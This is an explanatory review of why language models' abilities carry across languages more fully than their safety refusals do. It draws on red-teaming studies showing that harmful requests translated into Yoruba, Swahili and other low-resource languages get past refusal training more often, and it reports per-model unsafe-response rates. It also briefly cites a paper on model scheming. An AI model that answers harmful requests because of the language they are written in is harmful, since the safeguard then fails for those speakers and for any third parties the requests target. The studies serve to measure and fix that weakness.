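# Why capabilities generalise across languages further than safety fine-tuning does

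## Safety training, language resources and three explanations

Large language models are trained on a very large body of text. For many models most of that text is English, yet they can answer questions, translate and reason in many other languages. Cross-lingual transfer is the effect of training in one language on behaviour in another. Developers also train models to decline harmful requests, mostly in English. In some models and some languages, those refusals transfer less well than the abilities do, and researchers disagree about why.

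Around 42 million people speak Yoruba in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 openly harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged whether each reply showed that the model had understood the request, and whether the reply was harmful. The published rates are based on a sample of about 120 replies per model and language. By their count, GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, understood 72% of the Yoruba requests and refused 1% of them, compared with 47% refused in English. It gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in English and 41% in Yoruba.

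Poor understanding of Yoruba explains why some models failed to refuse requests in it, but not why GPT-4o mini did. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, also refused none of the Yoruba requests, but it understood only 8% of them, and some of its replies just repeated the prompt. GPT-4o mini is not representative of all commercial models, since Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still refused more than half of the Yoruba requests in the same test. None of the six models tested is a current frontier model.

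GPT-4o mini's comprehension score was 50% in English, lower than its 72% in Yoruba, which cannot be literally right. Perhaps the annotators gave some curt English refusals no credit for understanding, though Gemini's refusals evidently did get credit. If so, the Yoruba score is high partly because the model refused so little. The puzzle remains, because GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to two in five requests, and a model can hardly give a usable harmful answer to a request it has not understood.

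The case also shows why safety needs more than one measure. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so that score means little without the refusal rate for harmless ones. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two rates for harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because a model may neither refuse a request nor answer it harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused none of the Yoruba requests but gave harmful answers to only 11%. Capability here means what a model can do, such as reason or answer exam questions, as distinct from what its developer has trained it to decline.

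### Where each language enters training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest model in that family was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens, with a data mix that was 8% multilingual text and 42% mathematics, reasoning and code. Any Yoruba grammar or Thai vocabulary the model learns comes mostly from this stage. The model does not yet consistently behave like an assistant, let alone refuse requests.

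The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers assemble example conversations with good replies and train the model to reproduce those replies. Safety fine-tuning starts here, with examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. In Meta's general "helpfulness" mix, 3.01% of the examples were multilingual, and Meta prepared such data for German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Human annotators supplied 2.4% of the multilingual examples, and most of the rest came from existing language-processing datasets and translated reasoning problems. The 3.01% figure describes helpfulness data, so it does not measure how much refusal training took place outside English.

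In preference tuning, annotators compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Of Meta's comparisons, 5.19% were multilingual. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these comparisons, raising its probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against an earlier, frozen copy of the same model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first uses the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies as people would. The main model then writes new replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

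Reward models matter even where DPO does the final tuning. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3, which went through six rounds of tuning, but it also trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate replies for the fine-tuning data. A reward model trained mostly on English comparisons has to generalise from them when it scores replies in other languages, and its errors can pass into the next round of training data.

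The multilingual shares of 8%, 3% and 5% do not fall steadily from step to step, but the number of languages does tend to fall, even in projects designed to cover many languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Swiss family of open models, also called Apertus, was pretrained on 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English, but that its later training covered 149.

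Safety data covers an even narrower range of languages. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) found that most of it centred on English or Chinese. They also looked at 24 highly ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty offered wide multilingual support, but the developers described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing for only five.

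### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text of a request into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, including 28,000 that Meta added to support languages other than English. Text in a language the vocabulary covers poorly breaks into many short fragments. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user, argues that this fragmentation degrades the model's internal representation of meaning, so that learned refusals fail to trigger. This is plausible, but the effect of fragmentation is hard to distinguish from that of a shortage of data, because the languages that fragment most are often the ones with the least text.

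The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), and passes it through a series of layers (32 in that model). Each layer computes a change and adds it to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is an activation. Each layer contains smaller units called neurons, which respond to patterns in the vector and contribute to the change. The same set of weights handles every language, which is why training in English can affect the model's behaviour in Yoruba.

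A vector is also a point in space, so researchers can measure where a request's activations lie. Suppose that at some layer the activations for harmful requests cluster in one region and those for harmless requests in another. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) compares this direction across languages. A new request's harm score is how far its activations lie along the direction.

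### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

"Low-resource" refers to text available for training and has little to do with numbers of speakers, as Yoruba shows. Developers rarely publish the exact languages in their pretraining data, so researchers need a stand-in. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages:

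| Level | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in the study |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The proxy is coarse, as Aziz and his co-authors acknowledge. Common Crawl assigns each page a primary language with an automatic detector that recognises 160 languages and sometimes makes mistakes. The shares therefore count pages, not the tokens left after a developer's filtering. They also put Dutch in the same class as English, though English has far more text. Most importantly, the shares don't measure safety examples, which one of the explanations below depends on. Other researchers define the classes differently, so "low-resource" can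 cover different languages in different studies.

### What each explanation predicts

In 2025 Yong and colleagues still listed as an open question why refusal training transfers poorly across languages. The three proposed explanations are unequal data, shallow fine-tuning, and the geometry of the model's internal representations.

The most obvious explanation is unequal data. If it is right, the safety gap between English and another language should be wider when that language has less data, and adding data in that language should close it. The shortage could be in pretraining data or in safety data. In the first case, the model has seen too little Yoruba, for example, to represent a Yoruba request properly, so its refusals suffer along with its other abilities. More ordinary Yoruba text should then help, even if it contains no refusals. In the second case, the model may know Yoruba well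 but have seen no examples of refusing in it. A modest number of Yoruba refusals should then help, while more ordinary Yoruba text should not.

Comparing languages that rank differently in pretraining data and safety data can distinguish these two versions. Japanese makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl but is not among the seven languages for which Meta prepared fine-tuning data, while Thai makes up less than 1% and is among them. Suppose Common Crawl is broadly representative of Llama 3's pretraining data, and Meta's safety examples were spread across languages roughly like its other fine-tuning data. Then the pretraining version predicts that Llama will refuse more reliably in Japanese than in Thai, and the safety-data version predicts the reverse.

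The shallow fine-tuning explanation attributes the gap to what the model learned from its English safety examples. Fine-tuning is brief compared with pretraining. Meta's largest models went through 8,500 to 9,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning at a low learning rate, after pretraining on trillions of tokens. Such training might teach a general rule about harm, or only a narrower association between certain kinds of wording and an apologetic opening sentence. If the association is narrow, refusals should fail wherever the wording departs from the training examples. A switch to another language would be one such departure, even if the model understands that language well, and an unfamiliar phrasing of a familiar harmful request in English would be another.

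The word "departs" makes this prediction ambiguous. A German translation shares almost no tokens with its English original, but the two might produce similar activations in a middle layer. An advocate of shallow fine-tuning needs to say which kind of distance counts, because if it is distance between activations, the explanation begins to overlap with the geometric one.

The geometric explanation begins from the fact that a missing refusal can come about in two ways. The model may fail to register that a Yoruba request is harmful, or it may register the harm without acting on it. As Aziz and colleagues point out, the output looks the same in both cases, and only the activations can tell them apart. The geometric account holds that the harm signal does exist in other languages but reaches the machinery of refusal in poor condition. That can happen in several ways, and each would call for a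 different repair:

- A weak signal means that harmful and harmless requests lie close together, so that no threshold separates them well. The model would need to learn a better distinction.
- With a shifted signal the two groups remain well apart, but the harmful requests score lower than their English counterparts and fall short of the level at which the model refuses. Raising the scores or lowering the threshold should be enough.
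- A misdirected signal separates the groups along some other direction than the one that drives refusal in English. Turning up its strength would then do little good. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) makes this argument, and concludes that the signal has to be reoriented.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes the general idea as a weak connection between prompts in the target language and the safety geometry of English, and it offers correlational evidence without claiming a cause. Because this account has so many forms, it can accommodate a lot of evidence that seems to conflict with it. It would be seriously weakened, though, if researchers found no trace of the harm signal in languages where refusal fails, or if correcting the signal left refusals unchanged.

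Experiments that change one thing at a time bring out the differences best:

| Change | Unequal pretraining data | Unequal safety data | Shallow fine-tuning | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary Yoruba text without refusals | Gap shrinks | Little effect | Little effect | Gap shrinks if Yoruba activations move towards the English pattern |
| Add Yoruba refusals | Little effect while comprehension stays poor | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks for wordings close to the new examples | Gap shrinks if the new examples strengthen or redirect the signal |
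| Rephrase harmful requests in unusual English | Refusals hold | Refusals hold | Refusals fail | Refusals fail only if harm scores drop |
| Alter activations directly, with no new training | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Refusals return |

The cells in the last row look blank because the explanations operate at different levels, and all of them can be true together. Unequal data concerns what went into training, while geometry concerns the state of the model afterwards, and unequal data may well have its effect through geometry. With too little Yoruba text in training, for example, the model may represent Yoruba requests in slightly the wrong place and give them low harm scores, so the refusal behaviour it learned from English examples isn't triggered.

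Some papers already combine these causes. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven pretraining coverage, scarce preference data from native speakers and poor transfer of safety representations together. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026), a paper on covert misbehaviour by models, suggests that the internal circuits on which safe behaviour depends may not cover low-resource languages. Meta's testers named both missing safety data and weak generalisation as possible reasons for failures in such languages.

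This overlap makes any successful repair harder to interpret. If shifting the activations restores refusals in Yoruba, then the activations were part of the cause, but a shortage of Yoruba text may still be what distorted them.

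## How capabilities come to be shared across languages

A shortage of Yoruba text should show up in exam results as well as in refusals, but the strongest commercial models now lose very little on exam questions in Yoruba. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of documentation for the company's Claude models, compares each model's Global-MMLU results with its own results in English, which count as 100%:

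| Model | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable 5.2 is the strongest of the four. Haiku 5.5, which belongs to Anthropic's lightweight line, still performs much worse in the languages with the least text.

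The scale makes weak results look slightly better than they are. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. A model that scored 90% in English and guessed in Yoruba would still get about 28% on this scale. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered. These made up to 1.7% of the questions behind a score, which is more than the whole gap between English and Yoruba for Fable 5.2, so differences of about a point mean little.

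An older table from Anthropic shows far lower scores, with 78.9% in Yoruba for Claude Opus 4 and 46.1% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The two tables aren't directly comparable, because the older one used a different translation of MMLU, by professional translators. Global-MMLU combines translations by professionals, volunteers and Google Translate. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MMLU-ProX* that this makes the quality of the questions vary in ways that are hard to measure. But poor translations would mostly lower scores, so they can hardly explain scores of 98% or 99%.

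MMLU-ProX has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages, with ten options per question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated them, other models checked the translations, and professional translators rated samples in 15 languages. Among the 36 models tested, none newer than early 2025, the drop from English to Swahili varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 80% to 72%. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft with 14 billion parameters, fell from 72% to 35%, and the 8-billion-parameter InternLM3 fell from 41% to 2%. Guessing would have scored 10%, so InternLM3 presumably failed to produce a readable answer most of the time, and its score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

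A gap like this can widen even while transfer improves. On a short version of MMLU-ProX, the gap between English and other languages was 2.7 points for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 6.4 points for the largest. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, point out that a model with a low English score can't score much lower in other languages. They ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line through zero that predicts a model's success in other languages from its success in English. They use the slope to measure transfer, and a slope of 1 would mean that success in English carries over fully. Transfer rose from 0.58 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.77 in the largest. They tested 20 models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and concluded that transfer on MMLU-ProX and on a mathematics test is nearly solved.

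### One question in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, handles several languages. The researchers gave the model three sentences, one each in English, French and Chinese, whose correct completion was the opposite of "small". To follow the computation, they trained a stand-in for the model with 30 million features in place of its neurons. A feature is inactive on most text and becomes active for something that people can often name, such as small size or a French quotation mark. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

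In the French version, the word for "opposite", *contraire*, is split into several tokens. Early layers combine these and activate features for the idea of an opposite, while *petit* activates features for small size. Other early features indicate that the text is French. In the middle layers, the features for "opposite" and "small" lead to features for large size, which respond to the idea in any of the three languages. The last layers combine these features with the information that the text is French, and the model outputs a French word for "large". The English and Chinese versions work in much the same way.

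Of the 27 features in the shared part of this computation, 20 were active in all three languages. Only 10 influenced the answer enough in all three to remain after the researchers removed the weaker connections. The computations are therefore similar but not identical.

The researchers tested this account by altering the real model, one part of the computation at a time:

- They suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" that they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small", in whichever language the prompt was in.
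- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot", in the right language each time.
- They replaced the early features that register the language. The answer kept its meaning but came out in the new language.

These interventions are better evidence than the traced connections because they change what the model does. But the synonym swap worked only at about four times the features' normal activation, a threshold that was fairly consistent across the three languages. The example is also a favourable one, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in this example, the method does not explain an important link between "opposite" and "large", because the link runs through attention, the part of each layer that moves information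 between tokens.

The researchers tested whether the pattern was general by running paragraphs on many topics through the model, along with French and Chinese translations, and counting the features each paragraph shared with its translation. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably for language pairs that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese. English was still the default output language. The features for "large" had stronger direct connections to the English word, while output in other languages depended more on additional features that steer the answer into the right language.

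### Concepts or hidden English?

A popular idea is that such models translate everything into English, process it in English and translate the result back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) tested this on Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose pretraining text was 89.7% English. Normally, the output step multiplies the last layer's activation, *h*, by a matrix *U* to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The paper used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same step to activations from the middle layers to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

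One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the translation of *fleur*. For prompts of this type, the first 40 layers of the 80-layer Llama 2 yielded no sensible word. From layer 41 to about layer 70, the most likely output was the English word ("flower" in this example), although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the most likely output only in the last ten layers.

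Wendler and colleagues suggested that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English text. They did not conclude that the model translates into English, because the logit lens picks up only the part of an activation that lines up with output words, and that part was small in the middle layers. They also called their tasks toy-like, since each had a single word as its right answer.

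If the training text determines which words lie closest, the middle layers of a model trained mostly on Chinese should be closer to Chinese words. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found this in one such model, Baichuan-2, even when the input was English. In BLOOM, whose training data was more evenly balanced, no language's words were clearly closest. Yet in all four of the 7–8 billion parameter models compared, including BLOOM, a sentence and its translation produced more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This test used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. So the prominence of English seems to come from the training mix, and models can share meanings across languages without it.

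Similar activations could still be a by-product that the model never uses. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Separating Tongue from Thought* by copying activations from one run of a model into another. In one run, Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, translated "book" from German to Italian. In the other, it translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the book run into the lemon run, at a single layer each time. When they copied it at layer 11 or earlier, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and from about layer 17 it answered "book" in Italian. The model had evidently determined the output language before the concept, so copying at the layers in between could change the language without changing the concept.

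That result left open whether the model represents "book" the same way when it reads the word in German and in Russian. Averaging the activations for "book" from five languages improved the model's translation into Chinese, whereas averaging different representations should have produced a muddle. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other open models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

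They also suggest that shared concepts would explain why safety tuning in English carries over to other languages at all. This is reasonable, since a refusal that depends on a shared concept of harm would not need relearning in each language. But they tested simple concepts, like a book or a lemon, and did not study words tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The concept of a harmful request is much more abstract than the ones they tested, and it's not obvious that languages share it to the same degree.

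Grammar falls between these two cases. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a few active features. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to detect a category such as plural number or past tense from the middle layer, and listed the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were the same for the same category in different languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in two or more languages reduced the classifiers' accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it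 to 64%.

The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text, which may have made features specific to other languages harder to find, though Brinkmann and colleagues did check that the autoencoders reconstructed activations for other languages well. Even so, "up to half" allows for many features that one language doesn't share with another.

Two papers from October 2026 complicate the layered picture. *Beyond Linear Concepts* measures how far English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same concepts. It reports almost no sharing in GPT-2, an older and predominantly English model, and more in multilingual Llama and Qwen models, so sharing depends on training. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* examines strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish. It reports that information about a text's language is spread throughout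 the model, whereas on the standard account it should be concentrated in the first and last layers.

### Why pretraining favours sharing

All languages share a limited number of weights, and much of what helps to predict text is the same in every language. Knowing that ice melts in the sun makes the next word easier to predict in Thai as well as in English. Storing this knowledge once takes fewer weights than storing a separate copy for each language, and text in any language can improve the shared version. Brinkmann and colleagues make this argument for grammar. They also speculate that training on a large amount of English may help, because a model that learns one language deeply could form general abstractions and later connect other languages to them.

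Cross-lingual transfer arises even without translated texts, as *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) notes. That paper follows a 1.7-billion-parameter model through early pretraining, using copies saved every 185 million tokens, and finds two main phases in how it learns to translate single words. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), activations in different languages began to align relatively early in training, and translated texts helped mainly during the first 20,000 steps. The number of neurons specific to one language fell quickly at the start and then rose for the rest of training, so a model can evidently build shared concepts and more language-specific neurons at the same time.

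How much a language gains depends on which other languages the model is trained on. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 languages in pairs, using models with 2 billion parameters, and measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. The baseline for each measured pair was a model trained on 42 billion tokens (*d*) of the target language alone. The researchers then measured how many tokens (*b*) a bilingual model, trained half on each language, needed to predict the target language equally well. The transfer score is (2*d* − *b*) / *d*. It is zero if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens, because that model has then read the same amount of the target language and gained nothing from the other. A positive score means that the other language helped, and a negative score means that it interfered.

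English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). Related languages helped each other, as with Spanish and Portuguese or Indonesian and Malay, but a shared writing system mattered more than a shared family. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so the typical partner hurt performance at this size.

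Help between languages was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (correlation −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but Chinese and Persian did not. English helped other languages more than they helped it. Results for low-resource languages were mixed at best, since Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language in the table.

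Interference grows as more languages share one model. Longpre and colleagues describe a model's prediction error with this formula, in which *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens per language:

error = *E* + *A* · *K*^0.11 / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^(−0.04) / *D*^β

*E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to experimental results. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that extra languages compete for a fixed number of parameters. The negative one, −0.04, means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because the model also learns from text in the others. To serve four times as many languages without predicting any of them less well, a developer needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. On these figures, interference is mild and affects larger models less. However, the formula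 describes how well a model predicts text, and a model can predict Swahili well without being able to use in Swahili the facts it learned in English.

### Facts that stay in one language

A fact that a model learns in English is often unavailable to it in other languages, although pressure to economise ought to make it available in all of them. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the crosslingual knowledge barrier and finds it even in models that translate competently. *ECLeKTic* (2025) therefore separates the transfer of knowledge from the transfer of skills, and introduces a test of knowledge transfer. The test draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and asks models those questions in eleven others.

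On that test, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B got 25.4% right in the other languages, and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B got 18.0%. Bajpai and colleagues' measure of transfer, a slope, was about 0.82 for both, so the larger model knew more facts but transferred about the same share of them. The barrier between languages may be larger than this fairly high slope suggests, because a fact with a single Wikipedia article may appear elsewhere on the web in several languages, and a model could have learned it separately in each.

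Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, ruled this out by inventing 2,048 facts, such as the existence of a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixing them into the pretraining text of bilingual models in known quantities. For example, some facts appeared 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic, and others 20 times in each. They then estimated how much one more appearance in each language added to the model's accuracy in English. A transfer score of 100% would mean that an appearance in Arabic helped as much as one in English, and 0% that it didn't help at all. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9% and one with 7 billion scored 5.9%.

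Differences in grammar or culture can't be the whole reason, because the same thing happened with two copies of English. Gaber and colleagues gave each copy its own set of tokens, so that "bicycle" was encoded differently in each, and trained models on both. The score was effectively zero, at −2.6% with 360 million parameters and −1.5% with 7 billion. The models learned nearly the same structure twice without connecting the two versions.

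This weakens the argument from economy, because training did not merge the copies even though storing everything twice is very wasteful. Models seem to need some overlap between languages where the meanings already match. When the researchers forced matching tokens in the two copies to share half of their initial vector, the score rose to 82.7%. For real Arabic, they replaced each word with an English counterpart while keeping the Arabic word order, and the score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. Spelling Arabic words in Latin letters had no effect, nor did giving the two copies of English the same tokens with scrambled meanings. Natural languages do share some names, numerals and borrowed words, which might be enough to align grammar and common concepts but not rare facts. These models were small and their training runs short by commercial standards, so the scores themselves shouldn't be applied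 to frontier models.

Writing systems also affect transfer in larger models. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) studied modern models that reason before they answer. After controlling for each model's ability and each question's difficulty, it found that failure was best predicted by a difference between the question's script and the script of the fact's original language. Differences in language and language family mattered less. Supplying the key names in the original language helped most where the scripts differed. Training two of the models to reason about how a name might be spelled in another script narrowed the gap.

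Whether a fact transfers between languages also depends on its subject. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) studies a bilingual model that learned English and then Persian. Only a small fraction of the facts it had learned in English transferred to Persian, and most of those concerned subjects known around the world. Facts about Persian-speaking culture transferred at much lower rates, although Persian speakers would presumably find them the most useful.

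Models sometimes fail to recall a fact in one language, such as Persian, even though they have stored it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) has models try other languages while they work out an answer. This improved knowledge transfer on the ECLeKTic questions by up to 21%, with no new training or outside information. It also helped with facts that were available in the language of the question.

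What a model learns from English safety examples might attach to concepts that languages share, as much of grammar does, or stay tied to the language it was learned in, as many facts do.

### Skills that vary with the language of the prompt

Some skills vary between languages even when the task involves almost no words. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three open models with around 4 billion parameters play simple games against themselves, with each side reading the rules and the state of play in a different language. The board, cards and legal moves were the same for both sides, so a model equally skilled in both languages should win and lose equally often. Across half a million games in eight languages, all three models played best on average in English, and Hebrew was consistently among their weakest languages. The ranking of languages broadly followed the models'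 Global-MMLU scores in them (correlations between 0.73 and 0.92). Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest average Global-MMLU score but the smallest differences between languages.

In some games, much of the loss arose while the model was reasoning. Gemma played noughts and crosses worst in German. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, it recovered 89% of the difference between its German and English play. In a simple form of poker, changing the reasoning language recovered at most about half of the difference, which was tiny to begin with. The Claude models also reasoned at length before answering, and Anthropic does not specify in which language. Their near-equal scores in Yoruba may therefore partly reflect good comprehension of Yoruba followed by reasoning in English.

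Nim, a game in which players take objects from piles, has a known winning strategy. Two of the models, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3, mentioned and played that strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew than in other languages. When they did mention it in Arabic or Hebrew games, they had usually switched to a Latin script partway through their reasoning. They had learned the strategy but often didn't use it when prompted in Arabic or Hebrew.

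## How far safety training carries across languages

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, and found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced another set, XSafety, on which ChatGPT responded unsafely 1% of the time in English and an average of 15.9% of the time in nine other languages.

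### Models that are least safe in English

Newer results on the MultiJail requests are more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models on these requests. The models came from five families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none is a current frontier model. The researchers ran most models at several sampling settings, which control how random the output is, making 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1, for step-by-step help with the harm, to 5, for a clear refusal, and grades of 4 and 5 counted as safe.

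English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 configurations. If the languages didn't differ, chance would produce about six. But configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 results are not independent. They are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counted by model, English was the least safe language in six of 16. Four of those six are presumably the Grok models, which differ only in version and in whether they reason before answering. So the reversal appears only in models from three developers, and the other ten models were less safe in some other language than in English. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

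A model can also appear safer in a language because it understands that language poorly. Anyanwu and colleagues saw this in Yoruba with three of their six models. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, had an unsafe-response rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. The rate was also 23 points lower in Yoruba for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 points lower for Qwen3 32B, again because of poor comprehension.

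To check for this in Grok, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for responses that showed a failure to understand the language. These are the results for all 16 Grok configurations together:

| Language | Unsafe-response rate | Responses showing incomprehension | Unsafe-response rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
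| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The correction, which also excludes requests that xAI's service blocked, barely changes the rates. English stays 6 to 10 points above the other three languages. The difference is largest in the configurations that did not reason first, where the rate is 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the configurations that reasoned first, the rates are 10.0% and 6.8%.

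This check catches only obvious incomprehension. It counts any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so a model would pass if it refused a Javanese request because it recognised one alarming word. The researchers ran the check only on Grok, because no other model family showed signs of the problem. They also examined by hand 300 prompts and responses from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, a pattern that is hard to explain as confusion.

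On a sample of XSafety, English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations joined the group and eight Grok configurations dropped out. The reversal therefore also occurs outside MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests. Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes it, but suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

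### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high unsafe-response rate in Swahili could come from a weak model, from a hard set of requests or from something about Swahili. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues fitted an item response model, a statistical tool from exam design that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here each configuration is a test-taker, each harmful request is a question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is:

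P(safe) = σ( α_i · [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%. The other terms are:

- θ_j, the configuration's general robustness.
- δ_jL, how much more or less robust that configuration is in language *L* than in English.
- β_i, the hardness of the request in English. Models often fail to refuse a hard request.
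- γ_L, the difficulty of the language, which is the same for every request and every configuration.
- τ_iL, the prompt-specific gap, or how much harder this one request is in this language than the other terms predict.
- α_i, how sharply the request separates robust configurations from weaker ones.

For English, δ, γ and τ are fixed at zero. In an invented example, a request has α = 2 and β = 0 and a configuration has θ = 1, which gives an 88% probability of a safe response in English. The probability falls to 82% in a language with γ = 0.25, and to 38% if the request also has a gap of τ = 1 in that language.

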